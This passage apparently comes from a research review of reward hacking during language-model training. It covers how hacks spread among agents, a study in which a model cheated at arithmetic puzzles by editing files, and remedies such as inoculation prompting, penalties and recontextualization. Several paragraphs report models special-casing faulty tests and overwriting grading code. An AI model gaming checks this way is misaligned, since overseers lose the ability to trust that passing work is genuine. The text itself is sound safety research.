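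Whether a rare hack spreads depends partly on how well the agents can solve the problem honestly. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it. Let θ₁ be the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and u₀ the chance that it solves the problem when none is. Hu and colleagues show that the share of hacks among passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

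kθ₁/u₀.

With invented values of k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.12, the share is multiplied by 1.2 if agents solve half the problems honestly, and by 0.75 if they solve 80% honestly. When another agent reviewed each program, fewer hacks got through, but the reviewers also rejected some correct solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed pytest.

Permission can also slow a model's learning of the real task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied arithmetic puzzles that a model can solve honestly or cheat on by editing files. A model that had imitated about 15,600 solutions, only 1.2% of them cheats, cheated in 96% of attempts after reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Of the several remedies compared,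 removing the cheats from the examples worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Penalizing detected hacks also preserved honest performance better. An honest solution earned 1 point, a hack earned 1 − p, where p is the penalty, and a failure earned nothing. Hacking therefore earned more on average only if the model's chance of solving the puzzle honestly was below 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, honest work is the better choice only for puzzles the model solves more than 75% of the time. Raising the penalty to 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%.

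One way to address the worry that permission encourages hacking is to use different instructions for generating answers and for training on them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes collecting a model's answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them as if the instructions had allowed it. The discouraging instructions should reduce the number of hacks, and training treats any that remain as permitted. Models trained this way were less likely to write special cases for faulty tests or overwrite the code that graded them. However, the model is trained on answers it gave to different instructions, and results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest this might make the permission a stronger trigger for misbehaviour.

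Inoculation is most useful when developers know roughly how a model will cheat but can't catch every case, as is common when training on thousands of programming tasks. Developers who can detect a hack reliably have little reason to permit it, since they can penalise it, remove it from the examples or repair the test. They also can't write the permission unless they know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.
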